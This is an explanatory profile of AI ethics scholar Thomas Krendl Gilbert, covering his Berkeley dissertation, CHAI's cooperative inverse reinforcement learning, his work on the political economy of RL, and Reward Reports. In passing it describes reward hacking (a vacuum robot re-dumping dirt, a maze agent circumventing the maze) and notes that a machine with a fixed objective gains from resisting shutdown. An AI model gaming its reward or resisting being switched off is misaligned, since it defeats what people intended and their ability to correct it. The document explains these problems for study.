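# Thomas Krendl Gilbert: From Machine Ethics at Berkeley to Hortus AI

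## Who is Thomas Krendl Gilbert, and how did he come to design a doctorate in machine ethics?

Thomas Krendl Gilbert is an American scholar of AI ethics and the founder and chief executive of Hortus AI, a company that aims to help local communities adopt AI on their own terms. His job title comes from *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*, an undated profile on the website of New America, a think tank. According to the profile, he also co-hosts a podcast, *The Retort*, and has written for *The Atlantic* and *Tech Policy Press*.

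Gilbert's recurring question is who should decide what an AI system is for. He came to it by studying political thought and then spending part of his doctoral years among computer scientists at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety research centre at UC Berkeley. There he began to criticize how AI safety researchers usually frame alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Berkeley had no department for the subject he wanted to study, so he designed his own degree, a PhD in Machine Ethics and Epistemology (the theory of knowledge), and completed it in 2021.

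### Political thought, then a degree of his own

Gilbert took his BA at Northwestern University and afterwards went to Denmark as a Fulbright Scholar. He also holds an MPhil in Political Thought and Intellectual History from Cambridge, according to *Tom Gilbert*, an author page that the AI research firm Emerj published while he was a doctoral student. Neither New America nor Emerj gives dates, so it is unclear whether he went to Denmark or Cambridge first.

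Gilbert (2021) recalls in the acknowledgements to his dissertation, *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, that the astrophysicist Piet Hut asked him in September 2015 what research he would pursue if disciplines didn't exist. Gilbert describes his repeated attempts to answer as the seed of the dissertation.

UC Berkeley's guide *Graduate Education* sets out the rules for individual or "ad hoc" doctoral programmes, which are open to students whose field lies outside every department and interdepartmental graduate group. A student must first complete at least two semesters in an existing Berkeley doctoral programme, with superior results, and then write a proposal for a course of study and find five faculty members to sponsor it. The Graduate Council has to approve both the programme and the student's admission to it. After that the ordinary requirements apply, including an oral qualifying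 examination and a dissertation that a committee of five must accept. The university awards the degree in the field the Council approved, so a dissertation's title page can name a field such as "Machine Ethics and Epistemology".

Under those rules, Gilbert must have started in another programme, probably rhetoric. He gave the Department of Rhetoric as his affiliation in July 2018, three years before he finished his doctorate, on a workshop paper he wrote with two Berkeley engineers and a student from the School of Information. The paper, *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018), criticised researchers on algorithmic fairness for attending mostly to the biases already present in training data.

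David Bates chaired the dissertation committee. Gilbert thanks him for "taking a chance on this project" and for seeing the application for an individual PhD through. The other members came from quite different corners:

- Alva Noë, whose writing on the philosophy of technology Gilbert drew on for his definition of machine ethics.
- David Grewal, who arrived at Berkeley in 2019, when much of the research was already done, and whose teaching, with Daniela Cammack's, lies behind the dissertation's use of Aristotle.
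- Anca Dragan, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper at the centre of CHAI's approach.
- Cathy Wu, then an assistant professor.

Tania Lombrozo and Deirdre Mulligan had sat on his qualifying examination committee.

Gilbert had no classmates in the degree he designed, but he found peers in a group of graduate students called GEESE. He credits them with helping him translate his "outrageously diverse interests" into something that computer science research could use. He also writes that neither his dissertation nor his PhD would exist if Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI, and Mark Nitzberg had not welcomed him there.

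### Rewards and what they leave out

CHAI's research, and most of Gilbert's, concerns systems that learn from a score. In reinforcement learning (RL), engineers train a system by trial and error to take actions that earn a high score over time. A rule called the reward function assigns the score.

A delivery robot might start each trip with 100 points and lose one for every minute on the road. The pavement route takes twelve minutes and scores 88, while a short cut through a playground takes nine and scores 91. After enough trips the robot will settle on the playground, because its reward function doesn't account for children. If its designers subtract 50 points for every collision, the robot will stop hitting people, but it may still cut so close in front of them that they jump aside, because it loses no points for that. The robot is working correctly by its own score, but the score differs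 from what people wanted from a delivery robot. Alignment means closing that gap.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats one such case from a standard AI textbook. A vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the same dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, 2022), a summary Gilbert wrote after his doctorate, presents RL as the automation of a loop that engineers already run by hand: they feed data to a model, use it to make decisions, watch how it performs and retrain it. A person still has to specify the rewards. Gilbert's own examples tend to involve traffic. A self-driving car may ignore pedestrians if its only reward is for not hitting other cars. A whole fleet could learn to block other drivers from merging onto certain highway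 lanes to make those lanes safe. A competent engineer could fill the gap in the single car's reward function, but the right reward for the fleet is harder to determine because it depends on who is entitled to use the road and how.

### CHAI's answer: a machine that does not know the goal

Russell founded CHAI in 2016. By April 2022 it had nine faculty investigators, roughly 25 PhD students, and branches at Michigan and Cornell (Russell, *CHAI Progress Report*, 2022). Its aim is "provably beneficial" AI. Researchers would be able to prove, under stated conditions, that such systems benefit people, and people would keep control of them even if the systems came to make better decisions than humans do.

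Russell blames the control problem on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and assume that the objective is complete and correct. He gives the example of social media platforms, which built systems to maximise "engagement". He says the systems did so by driving users towards extremes. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that writing a better objective would not solve the problem, because people cannot necessarily put their values into words.

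CHAI's alternative rests on three principles. The machine's objective is to help people realise the future they prefer. It is explicitly uncertain about those preferences, and it uses human behaviour as evidence about them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into mathematics in the 2016 paper. They describe a game with two players, a human H and a robot R. At each step both see the state of the world, s, and each picks an action. Both then receive the same reward,

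R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where a_H and a_R are the two actions and θ (theta) stands for the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each value that θ might have, and revises those probabilities as it watches what the human does. Since the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, it does best by finding out what the human wants, and the human does best by teaching it. Nobody has to program the teaching or the learning as a separate goal.

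A toy example in the paper shows why this differs from simple imitation. A human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

A person with θ = 0.51 likes paperclips very slightly more. Left alone, this person would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that interprets the choice as ordinary self-interested behaviour, and that started with every value of θ equally likely, would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person made one of each, the robot would infer indifference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore gains more than 4 at the end by giving up 0.02 at the start.

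Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as though a robot weren't there is not always the best way to show it what you want. This counted against inverse reinforcement learning, an older method in which a system infers a person's reward function from behaviour it assumes is optimal.

Uncertainty also matters for safety. Russell reports that machines playing such games defer to people and let people switch them off. A person reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine's present course is bad for that person, so a machine whose score is the person's own reward can expect to do better by stopping. For a machine with a fixed objective, the gesture carries no information, and being shut down only lowers its score.

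The game has only one human in it, however. Russell acknowledges that this human can stand for the whole human race only if one construes the race "monolithically". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned a group of people with competing objectives as an interesting extension but did not develop it. CHAI did work on this problem. In spring 2020, Russell taught a graduate course with professors of economics and philosophy on making decisions for many people. The centre also extended the economist John Harsanyi's theorem on combining individual preferences into a social one to cover people who also hold different beliefs about the world.

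That work is useful, but it still treats disagreement as a problem of adding up preferences that people already have. Political theorists have long asked the prior question of who gets to settle such disagreements and by what right. CHAI had reason to want people who ask that question. According to its *About* page, the meaning of "beneficial" depends on facts about humans, so the centre's task "inevitably includes elements from the social sciences".

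In his dissertation, Gilbert calls the 2016 paper's treatment of deliberation profound, but he rejects a premise of the field around it. The paper opens with a warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Gilbert writes that "purpose is not something we put into tools", which could be read as a direct reply. He thinks people work out their purposes as they use tools.

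### Research fellow at CHAI, law and society fellow at Simons

It is unclear when Gilbert joined CHAI, but the centre was publishing news about him by August 2020. CHAI's *Tom Gilbert Publishes Simons Institute White Paper* (2021), a notice dated 5 February, describes him as a research fellow and PhD candidate. CHAI's *Thomas Krendl Gilbert on TalkRL* (2021), dated 25 May, calls him a "CHAI researcher" and reports that he discussed the political economy of reinforcement learning and AI development for the public interest on a podcast.

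An old Federation of American Scientists profile, *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*, records how he described his research in those years. He studied the ethical and political effects of AI changing the setting in which people make decisions. The profile connects this with popular sovereignty, the principle that political authority comes from the people, as a way of "resolving ambiguities in norms". His practical case was automated vehicles, which he wanted to be fair to different groups, safe alongside city institutions and accountable to the public. These views come close to his later claim that the public should decide what AI systems are for.

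In 2020 the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, also at Berkeley, made Gilbert its first Law and Society Fellow. The institute hosts research programmes on deep unsolved problems in theoretical computer science. The fellowship supports one researcher who studies the broader social implications of a programme's technology, as CHAI's *Thomas Gilbert Receives Inaugural Simons Institute Law and Society Fellowship* (2020) explained on 7 August. Gilbert's programme was Theory of Reinforcement Learning, which ran from 19 August to 18 December 2020, according to the University of Florida's *Simons Institute Fall program on Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The fellowship included a talk on his dissertation in progress.

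The programme gathered specialists in the theory of RL for a semester, and Gilbert's job was to ask how their methods would affect everyone else. This work led to *Mapping the Political Economy of Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a white paper that CHAI announced in February 2021. The white paper uses autonomous vehicles as its case study. A chapter of Gilbert's dissertation has the same title, and he thanks the Simons Institute and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for supporting the research behind it.

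The organisers of PERLS (2021), short for Political Economy of Reinforcement Learning Systems, trace their work to the semester of the programme and to a reading group that continued through 2020 and 2021 and brought in people from law and policy. Gilbert's next job grew out of this work. In a notice of 28 May, CHAI (2021) congratulated him on his PhD and announced that he would join the Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, as a postdoctoral researcher that autumn. He would work there on expanding the PERLS community.

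## What did he argue at Berkeley, and with whom?

In 2019 Gilbert and two friends, Roel Dobbe and Yonatan Mintz, posted *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on why people can disagree about whether an AI system is safe even when they agree about how it behaves. The argument centered on one dispute over face recognition. The 2021 journal version left out the dispute and expanded the theory. By then Dobbe was in the faculty of technology, policy and management at Delft University of Technology, and Mintz was in industrial and systems engineering at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The three state that they contributed equally, so it is hard to credit any one idea to one of them.

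### A dispute that more data would not end

Amazon's cloud business offered Rekognition, a tool that lets customers search their own collections of images for faces. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with public arrest photos. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, 40% of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the tool was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon's researchers replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold (the minimum confidence score for reporting a match) lower than Amazon recommended for such a serious task.

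Part of this quarrel was about facts. Anyone could rerun the search at a higher threshold and count the errors, but the count would not settle whom the tool has to be safe for. Dobbe and colleagues think the two sides would still have disagreed, because they had different people in mind. Amazon had agreed with its contracted customers how the tool should work. The ACLU was worried about people outside those contracts, for whom correcting a false match afterwards comes too late.

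Greater accuracy might not help. Luke Stark, a critic of face recognition whom the paper discusses, argued that the power to rank faces at scale will push any government towards discrimination. If he is right, improving the tool's accuracy would make it more dangerous.

### Is there a fact about what is safe?

Philosophers have an old puzzle about vague words. If you remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time, at which grain does it stop being a heap? Dobbe and colleagues use three standard answers to this puzzle to sort the ways AI researchers handle disagreement about values.

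Epistemicists hold that an exact number of grains makes a heap, but we don't know what it is. Preference learning, including CHAI's approach, is the counterpart of this view in AI. The robot in CHAI's game doesn't know what the human wants, but the game is defined so that there is a definite θ to find. Dobbe and colleagues object that people's behaviour is sometimes too sparse to learn from, and that watching them closely enough to learn may itself harm them. CHAI was funding Gilbert when he co-wrote the paper.

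Others think the world contains no such boundary, so even complete knowledge would not reveal one. Dobbe and colleagues call this view ontic incomparabilism and connect it with critics who hold that no scheme could rank all human values. These critics tend to refuse bad systems. Dobbe and colleagues take refusal seriously but leave open how it alone would lead to a fairer society.

Under the third answer, semantic indeterminism, a heap is whatever a community agrees to call one, so Persians and Romans may draw the line in different places. Dobbe and colleagues see this attitude in research on algorithmic fairness, which has produced many competing definitions of "fair" and tools to go with them. They object that somebody still has to pick a definition, and they point to the European Commission's proposed AI regulation, which allowed the company providing the system to decide the technical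 details of compliance.

Their own position comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" when a person can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equal. The 2019 version gives the example of a banana and a doughnut at breakfast. Nutrition and taste have no common unit, but someone on a diet can choose sensibly between them. Chang calls such cases hard choices when a lot depends on them. She thinks a person facing one can create a reason for an option by committing to it.

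This explains why data cannot always settle a choice. Data can reveal an existing ranking, but two options that are on a par have no ranking until someone makes a commitment. In 2019 Gilbert and his co-authors called the whole problem "normative uncertainty". In 2021 they limited that term to what a system could in principle learn, and used "normative indeterminacy" for cases where people have no agreed standard yet.

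Applying Chang's theory to AI is a large step, because Chang wrote about one person making up their mind, whereas a face recognition system affects thousands of people with unequal power and no single will. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge this difference and conclude that hard choices in AI are political. They therefore need a procedure to replace Chang's individual commitment.

### What developers should promise

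The procedure is a set of commitments, which they define as developers' pledges to the people a system affects. The 2021 version has four stages, while the 2019 version has only design, training and deployment, and applies each to Rekognition.

Before any design work, developers should establish whom the system serves, who will run it and who else it will affect. They have to include enough people for the result to be legitimate, but still produce requirements that a team can meet. For Rekognition, this would mean deciding early whether police forces were intended users.

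Design then fixes what the model can represent. If developers leave out a feature, nobody can later argue about how the system should treat it, and including the wrong one may shut out objections in advance. With Rekognition, developers could either build in limits on use or let the algorithm extract any signal that raised its accuracy. The 2019 paper describes two ways Amazon could have responded to the ACLU. It could have moved to a more automated procedure, which would have been more accurate on the photos of Congress but given up direct human oversight. Or it could have proposed a governance structure to decide which uses were ethical and legal and which facial features the system might represent. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep open the option of not building the system if people still object after discussion.

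During training, a team must divide limited effort between checking that the system meets its specification and checking how it behaves in the world. Amazon had done a lot of the first kind of checking for ordinary commercial tasks, but the ACLU tried a task outside that range. Amazon provided a slider for the confidence threshold, with advice on how to set it. Dobbe and colleagues doubted that this would satisfy everyone with a stake, and thought some of the recommended thresholds seemed arbitrary.

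To describe what people can do when a deployed system fails them, the paper uses two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means complaining in a way that can change things. A business that dislikes Rekognition can exit by buying another product, but a pedestrian scanned by a police camera is not a customer and doesn't have that option, so voice matters much more. The paper suggests letting vulnerable groups opt out of systems run by public bodies.

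All these stages include channels for dissent. The authors borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that dissent is how a democracy learns that a law needs changing. They define dissent as feedback outside what the system has received before. By that definition, a star rating would hardly count, since it only answers a question the designers had already thought of.

Neither version describes a team that tried the scheme, and Dobbe and colleagues call their 2021 work preliminary. A company that finds dissent expensive also has a motive to ignore it, and can do so. Dobbe and colleagues recognise that a handful of companies control much of AI development, and they say that oversight needs "teeth", but they decline to recommend any particular law.

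### Problems that each field leaves to somebody else

Gilbert had already worked on related questions with Dobbe and members of GEESE, his group of fellow graduate students. In their 2018 paper on bias, Dobbe and colleagues looked beyond the prejudices already present in training data to two other kinds of bias. Technical bias comes from the way modellers build a system, and they treated it as a question about what modellers can know. Emergent bias appears once a system is in use, and they described it as feedback, because the system's decisions change the situation in which it makes the next ones.

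Gilbert wrote a broader survey with four GEESE members: Sarah Dean and Nathan Lambert from electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, McKane Andrus from the Partnership on AI, and Tom Zick from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean et al., 2021) compares three fields and the danger each developed around. AI safety developed around extinction, fair machine learning around inequity, and research on robots working among people around accidents.

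Earlier scholars had warned of "abstraction traps", the mistakes researchers make when their formal model leaves out the social setting it depends on. Andrus and colleagues argue that a field can become skilled at avoiding these traps and still leave the larger risk for somebody else to deal with. For example, engineers working on how a self-driving car changes lanes can predict how nearby drivers will react and add a safety routine in case one does something unexpected. But even an excellent model of the lane change doesn't cover what a whole fleet of such cars will do to traffic across a city. That is a sociotechnical risk, since it arises from the cars, the other road users and the rules of the road together.

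The authors criticised AI safety, the field of Gilbert's own centre, writing in 2021 that its social inquiry rarely went beyond threats to humanity's survival. They wanted fewer thought experiments about machines making paperclips and more comparison of how AI enters society. They proposed giving graduate students in AI clinical training on real public problems. Gilbert took up the idea in his dissertation, where he calls for independent "AI clinics".

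### A dissertation about roads

In *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert asks how people could use AI to reorganise the choices they make about living together. He opens by setting aside the common aims of predicting and protecting how people decide. Nearly all his examples are about self-driving cars.

A new tool changes the surroundings it was supposed to fit into, which Gilbert calls the problem of feedback. For example, nobody was considered a jaywalker until cars arrived. By the 1930s, pedestrians had largely given up the street and learned to see themselves as a nuisance to drivers. Engineers in 1900 couldn't have written a correct rule for jaywalkers, and Gilbert thinks engineers today are in a similar position with self-driving fleets.

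Gilbert has little patience with the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whom a car should kill when it can't save everyone. He says people drive to get somewhere, and a road where drivers must choose victims is badly designed. He prefers to think about stop signs, which direct drivers but are there because planners have decided what kind of street it is and who may use it. He compares them to the boundary stones of the Athenian marketplace, and predicts that fleets of self-driving cars will work more like stop signs than like drivers. He cites simulations in which self-driving cars could control highway bottlenecks once they made up 10% of traffic.

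He also applies CHAI's game to driving. If an owner teaches a car to cruise, merge and pass cyclists exactly as the owner likes, the game has succeeded, because the car has learned one person's preferences. But the road belongs to everyone, and making it readable enough for the car to learn this way would require new sensors and rules that other people would have to live with. Gilbert admires the game as a way of finding out what people would have to change for a machine to learn from them, but he doesn't think a city can use it to decide what its roads are for.

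Gilbert argues that designers should choose what the model represents, transport planners should monitor its effects on everything around it, and a public utilities commission should deal with questions of purpose. In one of his cases, a company that runs a successful fleet in a suburb wants to extend it downtown. Some planners fear that this will disrupt buses that poorer commuters rely on. The company offers to take over the bus routes too, but nobody knows whether people could afford the new service. Gilbert calls deliberation over such cases "machine politics", a phrase he added when he revised *Hard Choices* for the dissertation's last full chapter.

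### Putting numbers on a fleet's side effects

In one chapter full of formulas, Gilbert proposes rough measures, or proxy metrics, of how fleets affect mobility, the environment, local communities, infrastructure, business and traffic law. He bases them on the Human Development Index, which combined life expectancy, education and living standards and led development economists to look beyond national income.

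One example is access to decent food. Travel times from a home to food shops depend on the fleet's routing. Gilbert assumes that a household buys good food if the trip takes less than a fixed amount of time longer than the trip to the easiest bad option. The home then scores 1, and otherwise 0. If the limit is ten minutes, the grocer is 14 minutes away and the burger place is six, the extra time is eight minutes and the home scores 1. If new routing lengthens the grocery trip to 18 minutes, the extra time rises to 12 minutes and the score drops to 0.

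The score has the same flaw as the vacuum robot's reward, because the fleet could restore the score by making the burger trip slower. Gilbert recognizes this and grants that people might find it paternalistic.

Another formula concerns carbon emissions. A person takes a ride r when

u(r) ≥ α·t(r) + f(r),

where u is what the ride is worth to them, t the time it takes, f the fare and α the cost of their time. Suppose a half-hour trip is worth $12 and the fare is $5. At $20 an hour the trip costs $15 in all, and the person stays at home. If they can read or work in the car, their time might cost only $10 an hour. The total falls to $10 and they go. Total emissions can therefore rise even if no car gets any dirtier.

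If every car picks the smoothest available road, the damage spreads evenly and all the roads need repair at about the same time. This drawback is less obvious because spreading the damage evenly sounds fair.

Gilbert didn't test these measures on a real city and says they are only roughly representative. They are useful mainly because they give residents and planners something definite to argue about. They can't be used to decide whose interests come first. For example, a routing system that sends customers to one shopping street takes them away from another, and the formula for business activity gives no reason to prefer either.

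### Who gains control when a company optimises traffic

The chapter that the Simons Institute published as a white paper starts from the reward hypothesis, the claim that all intelligent behaviour amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Gilbert accepts that this works for many tasks, but he doubts that it does when people haven't agreed what doing the task well would mean.

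He imagines a self-driving car that arrives on time and hits nobody but often runs over bits of glass and plastic, especially in areas where many homeless people live. The company could improve the car's vision, strengthen its chassis or route it along cleaner streets. It could also press the city to clean the streets or move the homeless people elsewhere. The reward hypothesis doesn't help the company choose among these options, because each depends on a different view of what the car's job is.

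A company running a city's fleet would have to choose anyway. Gilbert connects this with the economist Ronald Coase's ideas that firms often handle information more cheaply than markets do, and that courts should step in only to allocate rights efficiently. He argues that these ideas, combined with the reward hypothesis, suggest that a company could add congestion, pollution and road damage to its reward function and find the best balance itself. Residents would no longer need to boycott the service or change the zoning laws, but they would also lose their say in what makes a good neighbourhood.

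He describes two ways control would pass to the company. The first is reward shaping, restructuring an agent's environment, typically by adjusting its rewards, so that it learns the best behaviour more easily. Society deals with bad driving in different ways: cities repair potholes, people put up with rudeness, and killing someone is a crime. A company that measures all of these on one scale has to decide how much of each harm to accept for a faster trip. If it is the only supplier in a city, Gilbert says, it has monopoly power over the meaning of good driving. Its fleet would wear potholes into the routes it used most, and the public would pay for the repairs.

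The second is information shaping, or limiting what the system can observe. At a four-way stop, people use eye contact, hand signals and horns. A car that measures only the distance to other vehicles misses all of these, and the city may be pressured to redesign its intersections to suit the car. Gilbert calls this monopsony power, the power of a sole buyer, because regulators and manufacturers would end up following one company's specifications.

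He draws his remedies from competition law. A fleet above a certain size should be a common carrier with a duty to serve everyone fairly. A public commission should set the limits on side effects, and the company should be liable when it exceeds them. Regulators should be able to inspect what the sensors take in. Cities could also require companies to share data, pay towards road repairs and open their software interfaces to smaller rivals, or cities could auction access to neighbourhoods.

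The worry about power is convincing, but the technical labels don't quite fit. As Gilbert notes, reward shaping isn't meant to change which behaviour is best. The power comes from choosing the reward and owning most of the cars, and a company with hand-written routing software would have it too. RL makes it harder for regulators to see what the company has chosen, because a single reward function adds the costs together. "Monopsony" is also a stretch, since regulators aren't selling anything.

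Gilbert also presented this work to RL specialists. In his 2021 interview on the TalkRL podcast, *Thomas Krendl Gilbert on the Political Economy of Reinforcement Learning Systems*, he and the host, Robin Ranjit Singh Chauhan, discussed autonomous vehicles and the commitments from *Hard Choices*.

### Someone still has to write the objective

An engineer could agree with all of this and still not know how to proceed. The fleet needs a reward function before it can operate, and a public meeting doesn't produce one. After months of discussion, people may disagree as much as they did at the start.

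Gilbert accepts that somebody must write down a number. He argues in the chapter on metrics that a crude measure of a side effect is better than none, and that if people don't decide a trade-off together, it will be decided arbitrarily or in private. In the white paper, an outside body sets the standard and the company's engineers define rewards that meet it. The car that runs over litter could stay on the road as long as its collisions remained below that body's threshold, and the company would be liable if the car turned out to cause traffic jams.

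*Hard Choices* argues that developers must settle in advance any disagreement that would stop a system from operating successfully, and leave the rest for the people affected to judge as they use the system. The initial objective is therefore provisional, and dissent is a reason to revise it.

This answers the charge that deliberation is useless to engineers, but it doesn't show that deliberation will produce an objective. The rule about timing depends on what counts as operating successfully, and Amazon and the ACLU disagreed about exactly that. These texts also don't give a voting rule, or say who should sit on the commission when residents can't agree on that either. CHAI's game with a single human doesn't solve this problem either, so Gilbert is no worse off than the approach he criticises, but he has mostly moved the difficulty to a public body.

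That body would also need to know what the company's system was optimising. Gilbert called for public documentation and outside audits in 2021, but he had not yet worked out what the documentation should contain.

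## What did he work on at Cornell Tech and with Nathan Lambert?

By February 2022 Gilbert was a postdoctoral fellow at the Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech, according to the author notes of *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. The plan was for him to expand PERLS there. His papers from Cornell Tech are still about who controls what an RL system optimises, but they are more practical than his earlier work. He helped design the kind of public documentation for such systems that he had called for at Berkeley.

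He did this mostly with three colleagues from GEESE: Tom Zick, Nathan Lambert and Sarah Dean, who was by then an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell. Lambert later moved to the AI company Hugging Face and then to the Allen Institute for AI, and his work with Gilbert shifted from traffic to chatbots.

### Four choices that engineers make early

Someone who builds an RL system has to decide how far ahead it plans, what earns reward, what it can observe, and whether it learns alongside other systems. In the 2022 white paper, Gilbert and his co-authors link each decision to a particular risk.

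A self-driving car with a planning horizon of only a moment may slam on its brakes just before every stop sign, which wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively. If the horizon is too long, the car may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a busy junction miles away. A longer horizon also requires more information about more people. The white paper calls the resulting danger "inappropriate flow", meaning that information passes between roles that people expected to stay separate.

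A badly chosen reward leads to reward hacking, as it did with the vacuum robot and its dirt. If an agent in a maze earns more reward the closer it gets to the goal, it may learn to go around the maze instead of through it. Engineers can look for such faults by removing parts of the reward one at a time and watching how the behaviour changes. But several reward functions may pass that test and still reflect different ideas of the job. The white paper suggests that someone training a robot to wash dishes should ask whether the task is more like designing a dishwasher, which changes what the sink and counter are for, or teaching a child to use the kitchen as it is.

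Engineers also limit what a system observes, because fewer inputs make learning easier. Tesla chose to rely on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses radar and laser sensors. Gilbert and his co-authors complain that Tesla didn't document how its choice affected following distance, safety or cost. Gilbert had already warned that cities might redesign streets to suit one dominant company's sensors. The white paper calls this "regulatory capture", a loose use of a term that normally describes a regulator serving the industry it is supposed to police.

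The last risk comes from training several agents together. The white paper relates this risk to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops working once people respond to attempts to control it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly caused a trillion-dollar market loss. Agents that learn from each other's behaviour could set off similar spirals before a regulator can intervene.

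Some of this evidence isn't about RL. The Tesla example concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels, and the white paper acknowledges that social media companies mostly used supervised learning too. It argues that repeated retraining by hand amounts to "human-driven RL". That is reasonable, but it means the paper's real subject is any system that learns from data it helped to produce.

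### What a model card leaves out

Gilbert and his co-authors want designers to document three kinds of feedback, which a thermostat can illustrate. A thermostat reads the temperature and turns the furnace on or off, which is control feedback. A smart thermostat also adjusts its own rule based on past results, which is behavioural feedback. If a whole town buys smart thermostats, the load on the electricity grid changes, and so may people's idea of a comfortable home. This is exogenous feedback, because it happens outside what the engineers modelled.

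AI developers already had two well-known forms of documentation. A datasheet describes a dataset, including why and how someone collected it. A model card describes a trained model, including its recommended uses, main scores and known ethical problems. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why issuing a new model card after every update wouldn't be enough. Successive updates can undo earlier efforts to limit harm. Model cards also don't explain why the designers used machine learning, or what evidence would change their minds. And a model can change while its interface looks the same to users.

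A Reward Report is meant to fill these gaps. It has six parts, and designers revise it as long as the system is running. The paper's most detailed example concerns Project Flow, a simulator for training self-driving cars to smooth out traffic. Cathy Wu, who sat on Gilbert's dissertation committee, helped develop it. Gilbert and colleagues imagine that California's transport department, Caltrans, uses a simulator-trained controller at a freeway exit on the border of Oakland and Berkeley. The controller recommends speeds to connected self-driving cars, which then steady the human drivers around them.

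| Part of the report | What the designers record | Entry for the imagined freeway exit |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who built and runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | Project Flow's team built it and Caltrans runs it |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures inside the reward, other measures to watch, and known failures | Reduce stop-and-go waves; also watch congestion and the number of vehicles getting through |
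| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom it affects, and how they can object | Oakland and Berkeley can contest its performance every six weeks |
| Implementation | How the reward, observations, algorithm and data work | Cars report their speed, lane and distance to neighbours |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how far to trust them | Simulated traffic, with conditions before the system as the standard |
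| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, what forces an early update, and the change log | Meetings every six weeks; a collision is grounds for review |

The second part matters most, because it separates the measures that the system is trained to improve from those that people merely watch. Designers have to explain why they left a measure out of the reward. They also have to print the reward itself, which at the freeway exit is

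r(t) = v_des − |v_des − v(t)| − α · Σ max(h_max − h_i(t), 0).

Here v(t) is the speed of the traffic, v_des is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and α is 0.1. The gap in seconds between controlled car i and the vehicle in front is h_i. A car loses points if its gap is less than h_max, which is one second.

Suppose traffic is moving at 20 metres per second and two controlled cars have gaps of 0.6 and 1.4 seconds. The reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 19.96, with 5 points subtracted for slow traffic and 0.04 for tailgating. Even a car with no gap would lose only 0.1 points. The main protection against crashes is that a collision ends the simulation, so the controller loses all the points it could have earned afterwards. A city engineer who could see the formula could argue about whether that arrangement is acceptable.

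### Trouble with the diesel trucks

A Reward Report differs from other documentation mainly in its change log. Each entry records the date, the change and the reason for it, so later readers can compare what the designers expected with what happened.

The freeway log begins in October 2020 with a draft based only on simulation. Caltrans puts the controller on the road on 1 January 2021 and agrees to meet the two cities every six weeks. By 14 February the controller is doing worse than the simulation predicted. The engineers decide they trained it on too short a stretch of road and extend the stretch from 500 to 800 metres.

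On 1 April, Caltrans reports that the controller behaves oddly around diesel vehicles. The officials start tracking how many diesels use the exit, but they leave the reward alone because accidents and complaints haven't increased. In May they note that diesel traffic at the exit has dropped significantly, and again they change nothing. Then residents near neighbouring Emeryville complain about noise and fumes from diesels on their streets. At an emergency meeting on 12 June, Caltrans looks through the log and concludes that the controller has been driving the diesels off the exit. The officials set up a task force and add diesel drivers and nearby homeowners to the list of people the system affects.

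The log helps because it connects a complaint in one town to a technical observation made ten weeks earlier in another. It also has limits that Gilbert and colleagues don't discuss. The officials had written down the problem twice before anyone acted on it, and Emeryville had no seat at the regular meetings. A report can list the people affected only after someone has thought of them or they have spoken up.

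The bigger weakness is that Gilbert and colleagues made up both the fault and the log used to catch it. The example shows how to fill in the template, but not whether a real transport department would keep such a log honestly for years or read it when something went wrong.

### Reports on real systems

Two of the paper's other examples come closer to meeting that test. One is MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. Its log covers real changes, such as the 2014 decision to stop making new users rate 15 films before they got any recommendations. Rating the films had taken 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% of new users never finished. The current reward is also simple enough to state in full. A film's ranking depends 90% on the rating that the system predicts and 10% on the film's recent popularity. But Gilbert and his colleagues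 reconstructed this log from a published history, so nobody at MovieLens had used it to make the decisions it describes.

The authors worked with Meta's own team on the report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot the company released in August 2022. This report is their best evidence that the template's questions are useful, because several had no public answer. Meta hadn't said how often it would retrain the chatbot or what would make it do so. The authors also question Meta's plan to improve the system through user feedback. Users reacted positively to only about 4% of the largest version's messages and flagged about 1% as off topic. If they react only to the very best and very worst answers, the chatbot may be much worse than its feedback suggests. The authors left some parts of the template blank, including the one on measurement, and as of January 2023 the log recorded no updates to the chatbot.

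None of this tests whether organisations that keep Reward Reports catch problems sooner than those that don't. Gilbert and colleagues set up a public repository where others could contribute reports, but they leave each system's designers to maintain its report.

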